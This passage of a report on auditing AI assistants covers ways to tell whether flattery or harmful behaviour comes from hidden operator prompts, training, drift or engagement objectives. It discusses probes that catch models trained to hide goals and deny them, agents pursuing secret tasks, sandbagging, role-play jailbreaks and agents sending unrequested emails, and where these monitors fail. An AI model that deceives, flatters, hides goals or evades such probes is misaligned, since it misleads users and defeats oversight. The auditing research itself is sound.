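Amram set the secret intentions by system prompt, not by training. In a further experiment that partly addresses this limitation, Amram trained fresh copies of Olmo on the filtered replies, then questioned them without any system prompt. With 30 replies, the base model distinguished copies trained on the secretly harmful version's advice from copies trained on unprompted advice with an AUC of 0.94, the same as for the original models.

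These copies were no more harmful than the control copies when Amram gave them the opportunity to do harm, so the training passed on a trace of the instruction without any visible intention to harm. A working objective may leave a different or weaker trace. Amram cites a study by Lamerton and Roger in which black-box audits largely failed to find a narrow secret loyalty trained into a model, even when the auditors generated text from its base model.

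In the experiment, the method also gave the same AUC whether the trace came from a system prompt or from training. A header describes what the assistant is like, and an assistant that flatters founders because of an instruction may write much like one that learned to flatter them from raters. Scoring might help separate an encouraging coach from an assistant whose goal is to bring the user back tomorrow. It probably couldn't show whether the coaching persona came from the operator's instruction or the developer's training, so the investigator would still need to remove the instruction and run the assistant again.

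### Using the method on a closed assistant

An auditor could calculate these scores for a closed assistant without access to its weights or probabilities. They would need the assistant's replies, a list of explanations and another developer's open base model, though using that model loses some accuracy. When scoring advice written by Olmo, the base model of Qwen2.5, a family from Alibaba, reached an AUC of 0.82 for distinguishing secret harm from no prompt. Qwen's post-trained model reached only 0.61, although Amram gave it the exact system prompts. Olmo's base model reached only 0.68 for distinguishing secret harm from secret friendship in Qwen's advice.

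Interpreting the scores would be harder. To calibrate them, the auditor has to write the system prompt for the same model, which is possible if the developer also sells access to it. If the product runs on a specially trained version, the model sold separately may be a poor substitute. The auditor also can't remove the operator's hidden instructions from the product, which will affect the wording of its replies in ways none of the headers describe.

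The auditor could put the same 30 questions to the product and to the rented model under each candidate prompt, then see which group the product's scores fall into. A clear result would be a reason to test that explanation first, but it wouldn't be strong enough to accuse an operator. All the evidence comes from one independent researcher's work with 7-billion-parameter models from two families, and the same signal may not exist in a far larger assistant with a system prompt several pages long.

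### Checking whether a known system prompt is in use

Sometimes the auditor already suspects a specific prompt, for example because an operator published it or an old version leaked. Levin et al. (2025) designed a statistical test for this case that compares the assistant's replies with those of a model known to be using that prompt.

*Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) describes the test. The auditor asks both systems the same questions several times. Software converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It averages the embeddings for each system and measures how closely the two averages agree. It then repeatedly shuffles the replies to each question between the two systems at random, measuring the agreement each time. The $p$-value is the share of shuffles in which the averages agree no better than the original averages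 did. If it is below 0.05, the auditor concludes that the prompts differ.

The test can't confirm that two prompts are the same. A high $p$-value means only that the auditor hasn't found a difference, perhaps because there were too few replies or because none of the questions were relevant to the instruction. For example, the auditor would have to ask about business plans to detect an instruction to encourage founders.

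Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for changes over time. They collected replies from a model, changed its system prompt in most cases, and collected replies again. Some of the new prompts added a religious outlook, and others described a believer in a political conspiracy theory who lets the theory influence replies without mentioning it. Across all their experiments with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, the test missed 10 of 454 changed prompts and gave 5 false alarms on 196 unchanged ones.

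These figures are impressive for a test that needs only replies, but its result is much less informative than a likelihood ratio because it shows that something changed, but not what. In these experiments only the system prompt could have changed, whereas in a real product the developer might have updated the model that week.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *AgentProv* how easily the effects of a system prompt can be mistaken for those of a different model. They examined tests meant to tell customers whether a company is secretly running a different model from the one it advertises. When the company had only added a system prompt, two tests based on the text of replies wrongly reported a different model in 67% and 53% of cases.

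Their own test records which tool the model chooses and ignores the text. It offers several tools that do the same job, such as sending an email through Gmail, Outlook or Yahoo, and repeats the choice 50 times in each of 20 situations. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and the test separated all 630 pairs of different models. Adding a system prompt caused a false report in only 7% of cases.

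Using both kinds of test could help narrow down the cause of a change. If the wording of the replies has changed but the tool choices haven't, a new instruction is more likely than a new model. This rule fails if the new instruction is about tools, such as one telling the assistant to use the operator's own calendar. The auditor also has to be able to offer the model tools, which is normal through an API but unusual in a finished app.

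Anyone who runs such tests regularly will get false alarms. Fifty-two weekly tests at the 0.05 level would produce two or three a year even if nothing changed. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) face the same problem when they compare many features of a model's writing, such as its sentiment and the variety of its vocabulary. One of their remedies is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. A year of weekly tests would then need a threshold of about 0.001.

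### Similarity to examples of good and bad behaviour

A still simpler approach compares text with a list of examples. Wang (2026), in *Nautilus Compass*, offers this as a way to detect persona drift in coding agents without access to the model's weights. The list contains short sentences describing good habits, such as checking the live website after an update, and bad ones, such as assuming that the update worked. The software turns these sentences and a new message into embeddings. It then calculates

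$$D = s^{+} - s^{-},$$

where $s^{+}$ is the message's average similarity to the three closest good examples and $s^{-}$ its average similarity to the three closest bad ones. If these are 0.48 and 0.53, $D$ is −0.05, which is below the alarm threshold of −0.032.

The software scores the user's messages, not the assistant's replies. If the founder types "What do you think of the latest version?" on the second day and again on the fourteenth, both messages get the same score from the same list, even if the assistant has gone from criticism to flattery in between. The score can be used to spot requests that resemble ones that caused trouble before, but it can't show that the assistant has drifted.

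The reported accuracy is also doubtful. Wang's abstract gives an AUC of 0.83 on messages from real coding sessions that weren't used to build the list. But in the section on those messages, Wang writes that the results will follow later. The results do include an AUC of 0.8352, but on 100 messages that Wang wrote for the purpose. It rose to 0.92 after Wang added ten bad examples based on messages that the software had got wrong, and Wang warns that the higher figure doesn't show how well the method would work on new messages.

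Google's Gemini Flash, an AI model, labelled each real message as aligned, deviation or neutral. Even a confirmed AUC of 0.83 would therefore measure only how well the software agrees with Gemini about what users typed. Testing for drift would require labels for the assistant's replies, preferably from people who had read its original instructions and didn't know which day each reply came from.

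## Reading the cause from the model's internal activity

Someone with white-box access can examine what the model computes while it reads a prompt and writes a reply, as well as the reply itself. If the meal-delivery assistant praises the plan, they can check whether an internal pattern associated with flattery is active and look for signs that the praise conflicts with information the model has.

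### Activations, directions and probes

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer, it produces a list of numbers for every token, often several thousand, called activations. People can't read these lists directly, but researchers can compare the lists from two kinds of reply.

Take a toy model with only three numbers per token. Its activations average (3, 1, 2) over many flattering replies and (0, −3, 2) over many frank ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0). Dividing this by its length, 5, gives a direction $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$. To read a new reply with activations $h$, a researcher multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results:

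$$z = v \cdot h.$$

For $h = (2, 1, 5)$, the reading is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 + 0 \times 5 = 2.0$. The flattering average has a reading of 2.6 and the frank one −2.4, so the new reply looks much more like flattery. The third number does not affect the reading because its average was the same in both groups.

The researcher can also add a multiple of $v$ to the activations while the model is writing (steering). If the replies then become more flattering, the direction can influence the behaviour and doesn't just accompany it.

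A probe is a small classifier that learns from activations with known labels. The simplest kind, a linear probe, learns a list of weights $w$ and a constant $b$, and converts the activations into a probability:

$$P(\text{flattery} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

A probe uses whatever separates the labelled examples. If all the flattering replies in its training set are long, it might learn to detect length instead of flattery.

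### Distance from the usual character

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's internal activity that measures how far the model has moved from its default character. They tested the open-weight models Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model played up to 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. For each role, it answered 240 questions under each of five system prompts, giving 1,200 answers, and an AI judge removed those in which the model hadn't taken on the role. Each model also answered the same questions in its default character.

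The researchers averaged the activations over each set of answers. The Assistant Axis is the average for the default answers minus the average for the fully role-played ones. As a check, they used a standard statistical method to find the direction along which the roles differed most, without telling it where the default was. At the middle layer of each model, the two directions had a similarity above 0.71, where 1 means identical. Consultants and evaluators were near the Assistant's end, and ghosts and bards were far from it. (Other directions could serve the same purpose. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar one only as a measuring scale, and doesn't claim that it is the unique direction for the Assistant.)

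Lu and colleagues then had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models being tested stayed close to their default character when the user wanted help with code or writing, but moved away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the position of a model's reply depends mostly on the latest user message. The content of that message predicted the position fairly well ($R^2$ of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its previous reply ($R^2$ of 0.10). In one conversation, Qwen began by playing a broker of insider information. A series of requests for practical explanations brought it back to its normal range, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs.

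So a model can leave its usual character without a long build-up. If the meal-delivery founder writes one evening that their savings are gone, that message alone might shift the assistant. But slower changes may not show up in short conversations. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports that some models' behaviour drifts substantially in long coding sessions, the kind of work in which Lu and colleagues saw little movement.

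### Limiting the movement

Qwen was more likely to give harmful answers when it was farther from its default persona. The researchers gave it a role, measured its position on the axis, and then asked a harmful question. When its replies were near the Assistant's end, it very rarely gave harmful answers. Farther away, the result depended on the role. An angel and a demon were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The axis therefore measures how far the model has moved from the Assistant, but not what kind of character it has moved towards.

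To limit the movement, Lu and colleagues set a minimum $\tau$ for the reading $z$ along the axis $v$. When the reading falls below it, the software adjusts the activations:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(z - \tau,\, 0).$$

If the minimum is 5 and the reading is 3, this adds $2v$ and brings the reading up to 5. A reading of 6 stays as it is. The researchers call this activation capping, and found they had to apply it at several layers at once.

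The researchers tested capping on 1,100 prompts that use a role to obtain harmful answers. It reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' overall performance on four tests of ability. (Anthropic's summary of the research gives roughly 50%.) The researchers chose the capping settings based on results on these same measures, so the reduction might be smaller on new prompts. Without capping, such prompts succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, so many harmful answers would remain even with capping.

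The researchers also replayed whole conversations with capping. In one, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered something about AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen originally drifted from its default and called the user a pioneer. When given the same user messages with capping, it hedged and didn't encourage the delusion.

A similar replay could help explain the flattery in the meal-delivery example. If capping brings back the criticism, movement away from the default character probably contributed to the flattery. If the readings were normal throughout and capping changes nothing, the default character itself may be prone to flattery, as seems to have happened with the GPT-4o update of April 2025. The axis can't reveal this because it measures distance from whatever character post-training produced. Lu and colleagues didn't test this use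 of capping, and it would need trials on models whose flattery has a known cause.

### A direction for sycophancy

Chen et al. introduced persona vectors in 2025 to measure individual traits, such as sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can extract such a vector from a plain-language description of the trait. The vector is the difference between two average activations, as in the toy example.

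*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) describes a version of the recipe. For each trait, the researchers wrote 20 questions and five pairs of instructions, with one instruction in each pair calling for the trait and the other for its opposite. Base models don't follow instructions, so for those the researchers described a character called Alex and had the model continue the text.

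A model processes the whole prompt before it starts to answer, so an investigator can take a reading at the prompt's last token. A high reading is a sign that a flattering answer may follow. *Neural Transparency* (2025) shows persona scores to people configuring an assistant, so that they can anticipate its character. The researchers generated system prompts that asked for a trait at five strengths, and the scores rose roughly in line with the strength requested. This shows that the scores follow the instructions, but it is only indirect evidence about the answers.

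Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, provide more direct evidence that the model's internal state before it answers affects the answer. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct pairs of instructions, one asking for sycophancy and one asking for the opposite. Changing the activations along a sycophancy direction only while the model processed the prompt closed 54.5% of the gap in sycophancy between the two sets of answers. But they shifted the activations by twice the natural difference along that direction, so the figure overstates how much the direction would ordinarily contribute.

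A developer can use the same kind of reading to screen training data. For each training question, the developer measures the model's activity along the sycophancy direction for the proposed answer and for the answer the model would already give. If the proposed answers average 1.9 and the model's own answers average 0.4, training on the proposed answers would probably make the model more sycophantic. The developer can start by inspecting the examples with the largest differences.

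This is simplest when training consists of example answers to copy. In the GPT-4o update, OpenAI suspected a reward signal from users' ratings. Ratings contain no answers to read, so the developer would have to take readings from the answers that the reward favoured. Readings after training are also useful. According to Lu and colleagues, Chen et al. showed that persona vectors can detect changes in character caused by further training.

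### Prompt or training?

A high sycophancy reading shows that the trait is active, but not whether a prompt or training activated it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that the internal patterns of a bad character instilled by training overlapped with those of one brought out by a prompt.

Comparing readings with and without the prompt helps to separate the two causes. It helps even more to repeat the comparison on a version of the model from before the suspected training. These readings are invented:

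| Model | With the coaching prompt | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before the suspected training | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| After it | 2.4 | 1.7 |

Here the prompt adds 0.7 to the reading in both versions and training adds 1.5 with or without the prompt, so training has the larger effect. If instead the reading after training were 2.4 with the prompt and 0.2 without it, and the earlier version's reading were 0.2 either way, the trait would appear only with both the training and the prompt, like the behaviours that training had tied to a particular prompt.

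It is best to take these readings just before the answer begins, because the assistant's own flattering words can raise them once it starts writing. Training may also have changed what the direction does, so the investigator should steer with it in both versions of the model and check that it still affects sycophancy.

A low reading along the sycophancy direction doesn't rule out sycophancy. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu measured how strongly the model preferred stored sycophantic answers to normal ones under each instruction. They then replaced parts of its activations with those from the opposite instruction. Replacing only the part along the sycophancy direction removed 29.73% of the shift in preference, replacing everything else removed 48.51%, and replacing the complete state removed 80.80%. Much of the difference between the sycophantic and normal states was therefore outside that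 direction.

This doesn't happen with every behaviour. In the same model, the researchers disrupted the computations behind refusals of harmful requests, and restoring only the reading along a refusal direction recovered 94.2% of the lost refusal signal. Sycophancy may be less uniform than refusal, since omitting an awkward fact and praising a bad idea might involve different computations.

*Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that one direction captures all of sycophancy. Directions for general roles, such as a sceptic or a judge, reduced sycophancy 68% as much as a dedicated direction did in a Gemma model and 98% as much in a Qwen model. The role directions pointed a largely different way from the dedicated one, but they might still work through the same mechanism, so the result doesn't establish that there are several kinds of sycophancy.

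### Probes for false statements

A sycophancy reading also doesn't show whether the assistant praised the plan despite having the evidence against it. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false. They count a model as believing something if the conversation contains clear evidence for it, if the model says it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or if the model had to learn it to do well in training.

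The FIBS dataset contains 163,016 transcripts, half of which include a statement that the model had reason to know was false. In many of the transcripts, an assistant answers a question and the user then asks something like "Did you answer accurately?" Some assistants lie in the first answer, some in the second, some in both and some in neither, so a probe can't succeed by treating every "yes" as a lie. The most capable probes combine activations from six layers and many tokens.

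To test a new conversation, the researchers add a follow-up question and supply the reply themselves, once as "Yes" and once as "No", then subtract one version's score from the other's. Anything about the topic that raises both scores equally cancels out, which addresses the objection that a probe may detect a topic rather than a lie.

#### Agents with a secret task

The probes were trained mostly on artificial conversations, but they also worked on agents that used tools. In 14 scenarios, an agent had an ordinary task, and in half of the runs it also had secret instructions to do something the user hadn't requested. An AI judge marked the first step that served the secret task, and that step and all later ones counted as positive cases. Earlier steps counted as negative, so a probe that only detected the secret instructions would have raised many false alarms.

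With the threshold set to allow false alarms on 1% of innocent steps, the best probe on each of the three largest agents detected these shares of the positive steps:

| Agent | Detected |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% |

When Qwen3.5-397B judged the text of its own runs, it detected 30.2% at about the same false-alarm rate. The probes had an advantage in this comparison, because they read activations from an agent that had the secret instructions in its prompt, while the judge couldn't see those instructions. The researchers also set the thresholds on the same runs used for the test, so the false-alarm rate could differ on new runs.

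Like other detectors of rare faults, a probe could produce mostly false alarms. If 100 steps in 100,000 served a secret task, a probe with the Qwen figures would detect 73 of them and falsely flag about 999 others.

#### Goals that training put there

The test more relevant to hidden objectives used eight versions of Qwen3.6-27B, each trained to pursue a goal and deny having it. The researchers asked each model about its own goal and about goals it didn't have. The same denial could be true from one model and false from another, so the words alone couldn't show whether a denial was true. The researchers kept only cases where the model's written reasoning supported the label, and removed that reasoning before using the probes.

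The AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight models. It was 0.81 and 0.83 on two models trained to hide information they had about the user's gender, and 0.63 on a model meant to underperform at mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that this last model may not have represented the goal as its own in that conversation. When they added an example of the hidden behaviour to the conversation, the AUC rose to 0.93.

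The researchers also tested a much simpler method, which compares the probability of the reply that would admit the goal with the probability of the reply that would deny it. It did about as well as their axial probe, one of the more complex designs, with a median AUC of 0.913 against the probe's 0.908. An investigator should try this comparison first because it needs the model's output probabilities but not its activations. Both methods require the investigator to ask about the right goal.

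For one of the eight models, the probe's results depended heavily on the active persona. The system prompt said whether the customer was on a free or an enterprise plan, and the model had learned to recommend a fictional company called Bird Labs to enterprise customers and deny doing so. Under the enterprise prompt, the probe detected 94% of the model's false denials and wrongly flagged 2% of honest ones. Under the free prompt, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. An auditor who tested only the free version could easily miss the problem.

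These probes also won't detect every kind of flattery. A model that learned from raters to treat enthusiastic praise as accurate might not represent the praise as false. An assistant can also mislead its user without saying anything false, by praising the name and the neighbourhood and leaving out the loss. The investigator could then ask whether it left out anything important, supply the answers "Yes" and "No", and compare the probe's scores for each. If the scores suggest that "No" is a lie, that would be evidence that the model had noticed the loss.

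### Finding the behaviour in the changed weights

Activations depend on both the prompt and the weights, so an investigator can test the effect of training directly by keeping the prompt fixed and changing the weights. Restoring an earlier version of the model does this in one step, but it also reverses everything else that training has changed since then.

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, look for the smallest part of the change that matters. They start with the weights after training and move selected groups of them back towards their earlier values:

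$$\theta^{*} = \theta_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(\theta_{\text{before}} - \theta_{\text{after}}).$$

Each group's $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. If a weight was 0.50 before training and 0.80 after, an $\alpha$ of 1 restores it to 0.50, and an $\alpha$ of 0.25 moves it to 0.725.

The method learns which groups to restore by giving each one a score. At each step, it picks a random number of groups as its budget and applies most of the restoration to the groups with the highest scores. The altered model answers some prompts, and another program rates the answers for the behaviour in question. The method then adjusts the scores to favour restorations that change the behaviour. Because the budget varies, the final ranking works for both small and large sets, and each larger set contains the smaller ones.

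In two Llama models, restoring 1 to 2% of the weights largely reversed one behaviour that post-training had added, while most scores on general tests stayed about the same.

A developer could try this on the meal-delivery assistant by measuring how often it mentions the loss. If restoring a small set of weights brought the criticism back while the system prompt stayed the same, the training change would be necessary for the flattery under that prompt. The prompt might also be necessary, so the developer should test both the restored model and the original without the prompt.

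The method doesn't show which training examples changed those weights. By itself, it also doesn't show whether the weights support a habit of praise or a goal of keeping the user engaged, since restoring them could remove either. To find out, the developer would need to test the restored model in situations where praise and engagement call for different replies.

### Larger models and closed ones

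Some of these findings may not carry over to the assistants people use. Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu studied one model with 7 billion parameters. Lu and colleagues studied models with up to 70 billion, none of them frontier models. Their models either lacked reasoning or had it switched off, and the users were simulated. Lu and colleagues also note that a straight line may be too simple to describe the Assistant, and that some of its character may not appear in the activations at all.

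The FIBS results, which cover five models from the same family, are more encouraging about size. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best probe detected 14.0% of the positive steps on Qwen3.5-2B, 46.2% on the 9B model and 74.7% on the 27B model. Detection then levelled off, at 75.2% on the 122B model and 73.0% on the 397B model. The probes therefore didn't fail on larger models, at least when the researchers trained a new probe for each one. A developer can't simply reuse one model's probe on another, because the numbers in the two models' activations mean different things.

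A good detector also doesn't guarantee a good audit, as AuditBench showed when white-box tools had mixed results. Probes are most useful once the investigator has a specific suspicion and a control, such as the same denial from a model without the goal.

Only the developer of a closed model, and people it gives access to, can take any of these readings. Anthropic worked with Neuronpedia, a platform for this kind of research, on a public demonstration that shows a model's position on the Assistant Axis during a chat. Users can see what drift looks like inside an open model. But the founder's assistant may run on different weights with a hidden prompt, so a reading from the demonstration model would be little help in explaining why that assistant praised the plan.

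## What users can test themselves, and what others must verify

The founder whose meal-delivery plan loses money on every order has no access to the operator's system prompt, the model's weights or earlier versions of the model. But they can run seven tests that take little effort by changing their own messages and some of the settings.

The first test only involves reading. In the others, the founder pastes the same plan into a new chat, asks for an opinion and counts the replies that mention the loss. Replies vary, so each test needs about ten chats. Suppose the loss comes up in 1 reply out of 10 before a change and 8 out of 10 after it. If the change had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about once in 180 tries. A rise from 4 to 6 is very weak evidence of an effect, because chance would produce a gap at least that large about two times in three.

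### From the settings page to a rival assistant

The settings page may list the model, the notes saved in memory and the user's custom instructions, which the user writes once and the app adds to every chat. The founder should copy all of this, with the date, before changing anything. A saved note that talk of losses discourages the founder would be a strong lead.

Next, the founder opens a fresh session with memory on, and then one with memory off, to find out whether the old conversation or the notes were suppressing the criticism. A new account is a more thorough reset, but it removes everything at once, so it can't show which part mattered.

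The founder then deletes the custom instructions. They may have written "keep me motivated" months ago and forgotten about it. That line is a configured persona too, so deleting it may solve the whole problem. Memory should stay off and the custom instructions empty for the remaining tests.

The founder then sounds keen on the plan in half of the chats and doubtful in the other half, as in the two-sided test for sycophancy.

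When the founder presents the plan as a stranger's, the assistant is no longer talking to the plan's author, whom it might want to please. If it finds the loss in this version, it didn't miss the loss in the founder's version because it couldn't read the figures. The founder should also test a version with prices high enough that every order makes money. If the assistant still complains about a loss, it is probably just harder on strangers.

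Finally, the founder tries another provider's assistant. Its weights, training and hidden instructions all differ from the first assistant's, so a better answer can't show which of them caused the omission. It would confirm that an assistant can find the loss in the text of the plan. If the second assistant also omits the loss, training could still be the cause, because Cheng and colleagues found that models from several companies sided with users more than people did.

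These are the simplest predictions for the four explanations:

| Test | Hidden instruction to encourage founders | Trained habit of agreeing | Drift over two weeks | Trained objective of keeping the user engaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the visible settings | No sign | No sign | Perhaps a revealing note | No sign |
| Fresh session, memory on | Loss still missing | Loss still missing | Loss mentioned, unless notes carry the change | Loss still missing |
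| Fresh session, memory off | Loss still missing | Loss still missing | Loss mentioned | Loss still missing |
| Remove custom instructions | Loss still missing | Loss still missing | Loss mentioned, as before | Loss still missing |
| Reverse the stated opinion | Praise for keen and doubtful founders | Praise for keen founders, criticism for doubtful ones | Loss mentioned to both | Probably praise for both |
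| Present the plan as a stranger's | Probably more criticism | Probably more criticism | Loss mentioned, as before | Probably more criticism |
| Try another provider's assistant | Loss probably mentioned | Loss may be missing there too | Loss probably mentioned | Loss probably mentioned |

The predictions for the hidden instruction and the engagement objective match in every row.

### Updating the odds with two results

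Suppose the founder gets two clear results. With memory off and no custom instructions, nearly all replies still leave out the loss. When the founder voices doubts about the plan, the assistant goes on praising it. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of the result without memory | Chance of praise for a doubtful founder | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
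| Hidden instruction | 30% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 60% |
| Trained habit of agreeing | 40% | 0.8 | 0.15 | 18% |
| Drift | 20% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Engagement objective | 10% | 0.9 | 0.6 | 20% |

Each row's final probability is the product of its three numbers divided by the sum of the four rows' products. For the hidden instruction, the product is $0.30 \times 0.9 \times 0.6 = 0.162$. The four products add up to 0.268, so the final probability is $0.162 / 0.268 \approx 60\%$.

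The tests have nearly ruled out drift and made a trained habit of agreeing much less likely. The probability of an engagement objective has doubled from 10% to 20%, but the probability of a hidden instruction has also doubled, from 30% to 60%. The tests didn't distinguish between these two explanations, so the founder still considers the instruction three times as likely only because they did at the start. If they had started with both at 20%, both would now be at about 40%.

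### Causes that a user can't separate

In another test, the founder says that they have found a good accountant and plan to stop using the assistant for a month. An assistant that merely agrees with its user should support this, while one that aims to keep the user engaged might find reasons to stay in touch. But an operator who wants to keep customers could write that aim into the system prompt, and the assistant would then object in the same way, because the goal would be the same whether it was in the prompt or in the model itself. When two explanations give every reply the same probability, the likelihood ratio is 1, and more chats won't change the odds between them.

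Users will also find it hard to tell a trained habit of agreeing from an operator's instruction to take the user's side. Both make the assistant follow the user's opinion, and both remain after every reset the user can perform.

A user also can't tell whether a sudden change came from an edit to the system prompt or an update to the model.

If the product names its model and the developer sells access to it, a technically minded founder can send the plan to that model without the operator's hidden prompt. If most replies then mention the loss, the problem more likely comes from the operator's version. But the operator may have retrained the model, or the developer's training may have tied the flattery to a certain kind of prompt, so the founder can also blame the wrong party after this test.

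### Five single trials of ChatGPT

TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* shows what a careful user can test in an afternoon. In September 2026, its writer opened a new ChatGPT account and tried five ways of inviting flattery.

- Asked whether social media has made people happier and more connected, ChatGPT agreed with part of the claim. Asked in a new chat whether it has made them lonelier, it replied "Broadly, yes".
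- The writer claimed that AI-written text is easy to spot, first as a novice and then as a technology journalist of 15 years. ChatGPT gave the journalist some credit but still disputed the claim.
- ChatGPT rejected the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, and held firm when the writer claimed to have researched it.
- It advised against quitting a secure job to build an app with no funding, plan or technical skills.
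- It judged the writer's intelligence "clearly above average" from one conversation, then added caveats.

The writer counted three cases of resistance, two of partial validation and none of outright sycophancy, and called the experiment tiny.

The article reports one run of each prompt. If an assistant shows no failures in $n$ runs of the same test, the highest failure rate that the result leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

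$$u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For a single run, $u$ is 95%, so ChatGPT's advice to keep the secure job is compatible with an assistant that gives bad advice most of the time. Five clean runs of one prompt would lower $u$ to 45%, and twenty would lower it to 14%. The five trials used different prompts, so their results can't be pooled into one rate.

Some problems with these tests would remain even with more runs. The answers on social media moved towards the writer's opinion, but ChatGPT may give more weight to the evidence for loneliness whatever the writer thinks. Repeating a neutral version of the question many times would show what ChatGPT answers when the writer gives no opinion. The intelligence test has no comparison. The writer may well be above average, so a fair check would include conversations by people who argue badly. If ChatGPT called them clever too, its praise wouldn't be evidence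 of the writer's intelligence.

A new account removes old chats and saved notes but leaves OpenAI's instructions and training in place. These trials therefore can't show why ChatGPT resisted in three cases, for example whether the cause was an update to the model or a line in a prompt.

### A larger test by the company that built the winner

Users take more risk when they experiment with an assistant that can send email and spend money. In *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents*, Olieslagers, Pujol and colleagues (2026) avoid this risk by testing agents in a simulated world, where invented businesses have websites, inboxes and phone lines and a simulated user answers questions.

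Some of the tasks are traps. In one, the user says "see what Dana thinks" about a draft they haven't approved for sending, and the agent should ask before emailing Dana. Every trap has a matched control in which acting is right. In this trap's control, the user says yes and the agent has to send the message, so an agent that never sends anything can't score well on both.

The researchers compared OpenClaw with Fo, a personal assistant. They also tested Fo without its guardrails, which check each action before it takes effect, and three ordinary models with the same tools and a one-sentence instruction. Each system attempted every task three times.

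| System | Trap runs that kept the user's trust | Controls passed | Errands completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three models with basic instructions | 59 to 75% | 94 to 95% | 50 to 64% |
| OpenClaw | 74% | 92% | 42% |
| Fo without guardrails | 88% | 93% | 70% |
| Fo | 94% | 91% | 71% |

Olieslagers and colleagues disclose that they work at Wajo, the company that makes Fo. Wajo therefore built the better-scoring agent, wrote the tasks and set the grading rules, and it could have tuned Fo to such tasks without intending to. OpenClaw also had fewer tools, and the researchers acknowledge that part of the gap comes from tools rather than judgement. They plan to release the simulated world, the tasks and the graders, which would let others repeat the comparison.

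The controls make the result more convincing than a count of violations alone. OpenClaw and Fo went ahead almost equally often when they had permission, so Fo's higher score on the traps doesn't come from holding back more in general. The score still doesn't estimate everyday reliability, because the researchers built the traps to provoke mistakes and didn't measure how often real users face such situations.

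Some of the samples are also small. Neither agent followed planted instructions in its six runs, but a failure rate of up to 39% is still plausible. The simulated user made wrong decisions 11% of the time, although the researchers excluded the runs where this changed a grade. They haven't yet compared the AI graders with human graders.

The most useful finding for explaining an assistant's behaviour is that Fo's model decided to send much the same unrequested emails with the guardrails on as without them. The guardrail held each message, and Fo then asked the user, so a user would see a considerate assistant even though the model's inclination had hardly changed. The guardrails improved trust by 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from just below zero to 14, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

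The researchers wanted to include Fo's closest commercial rivals but found no way to run them on the tasks automatically. An outsider who wants to test those products thoroughly has the same problem.

### What operators and developers could disclose

Much of the evidence the founder lacks is ordinary text that somebody else already has. The operator's system prompt is the most valuable piece, because with it the founder could distinguish an instruction to encourage founders from anything that training put in the model. Anthropic and xAI publish system prompts for their own chatbots, but this doesn't help the customer of another company that builds on their models. An operator could also publish one prompt and run another, though the statistical test for a known system prompt might detect this.

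A behaviour specification, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, describes what the developer intends, so users can recognise a fault. The flattery in the GPT-4o update was a failure by OpenAI's own standard, but users couldn't learn from the document what had caused it.

Change logs would help explain behaviour that began on a particular day. A useful log dates every change to the system prompt, model, memory software and tools. Suppose the criticism stopped on day five and the log shows a prompt update that day. If the operator updates the prompt on two random days a month, there is only about a 7% chance that an update would fall on that day by coincidence. If an update caused the change, a match is certain, so it is about 15 times as probable as it would be by coincidence. With ten updates a month, it is only 3 times as probable. The user's own dates matter too, because "some time last week" would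 match almost any log.

To explain a single reply, an investigator needs the model version and the complete input, including the system prompt, memory notes and tool results. For agents, the record should also include the operator's private messages, which Scott Shambaugh lacked when he investigated MJ Rathbun.

Whoever keeps the log shouldn't be able to rewrite it, and an agent with access to its own files might be able to. Olieslagers and colleagues deal with a related problem by checking the simulated businesses' records and mailboxes before they read the agent's report. In a real dispute, the email provider or the bank may hold the equivalent records. The founder can at least export the conversation and the memory notes before the software trims them.

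Complete logs would contain other people's emails and perhaps trade secrets, so no operator will publish them in full. That leaves the question of whom to trust with the private material.

### Assessors inside the laboratories

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let independent evaluators work inside their companies. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), the six-person team has company computers, office space and internal tools similar to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in a few defined categories, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were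 justified.

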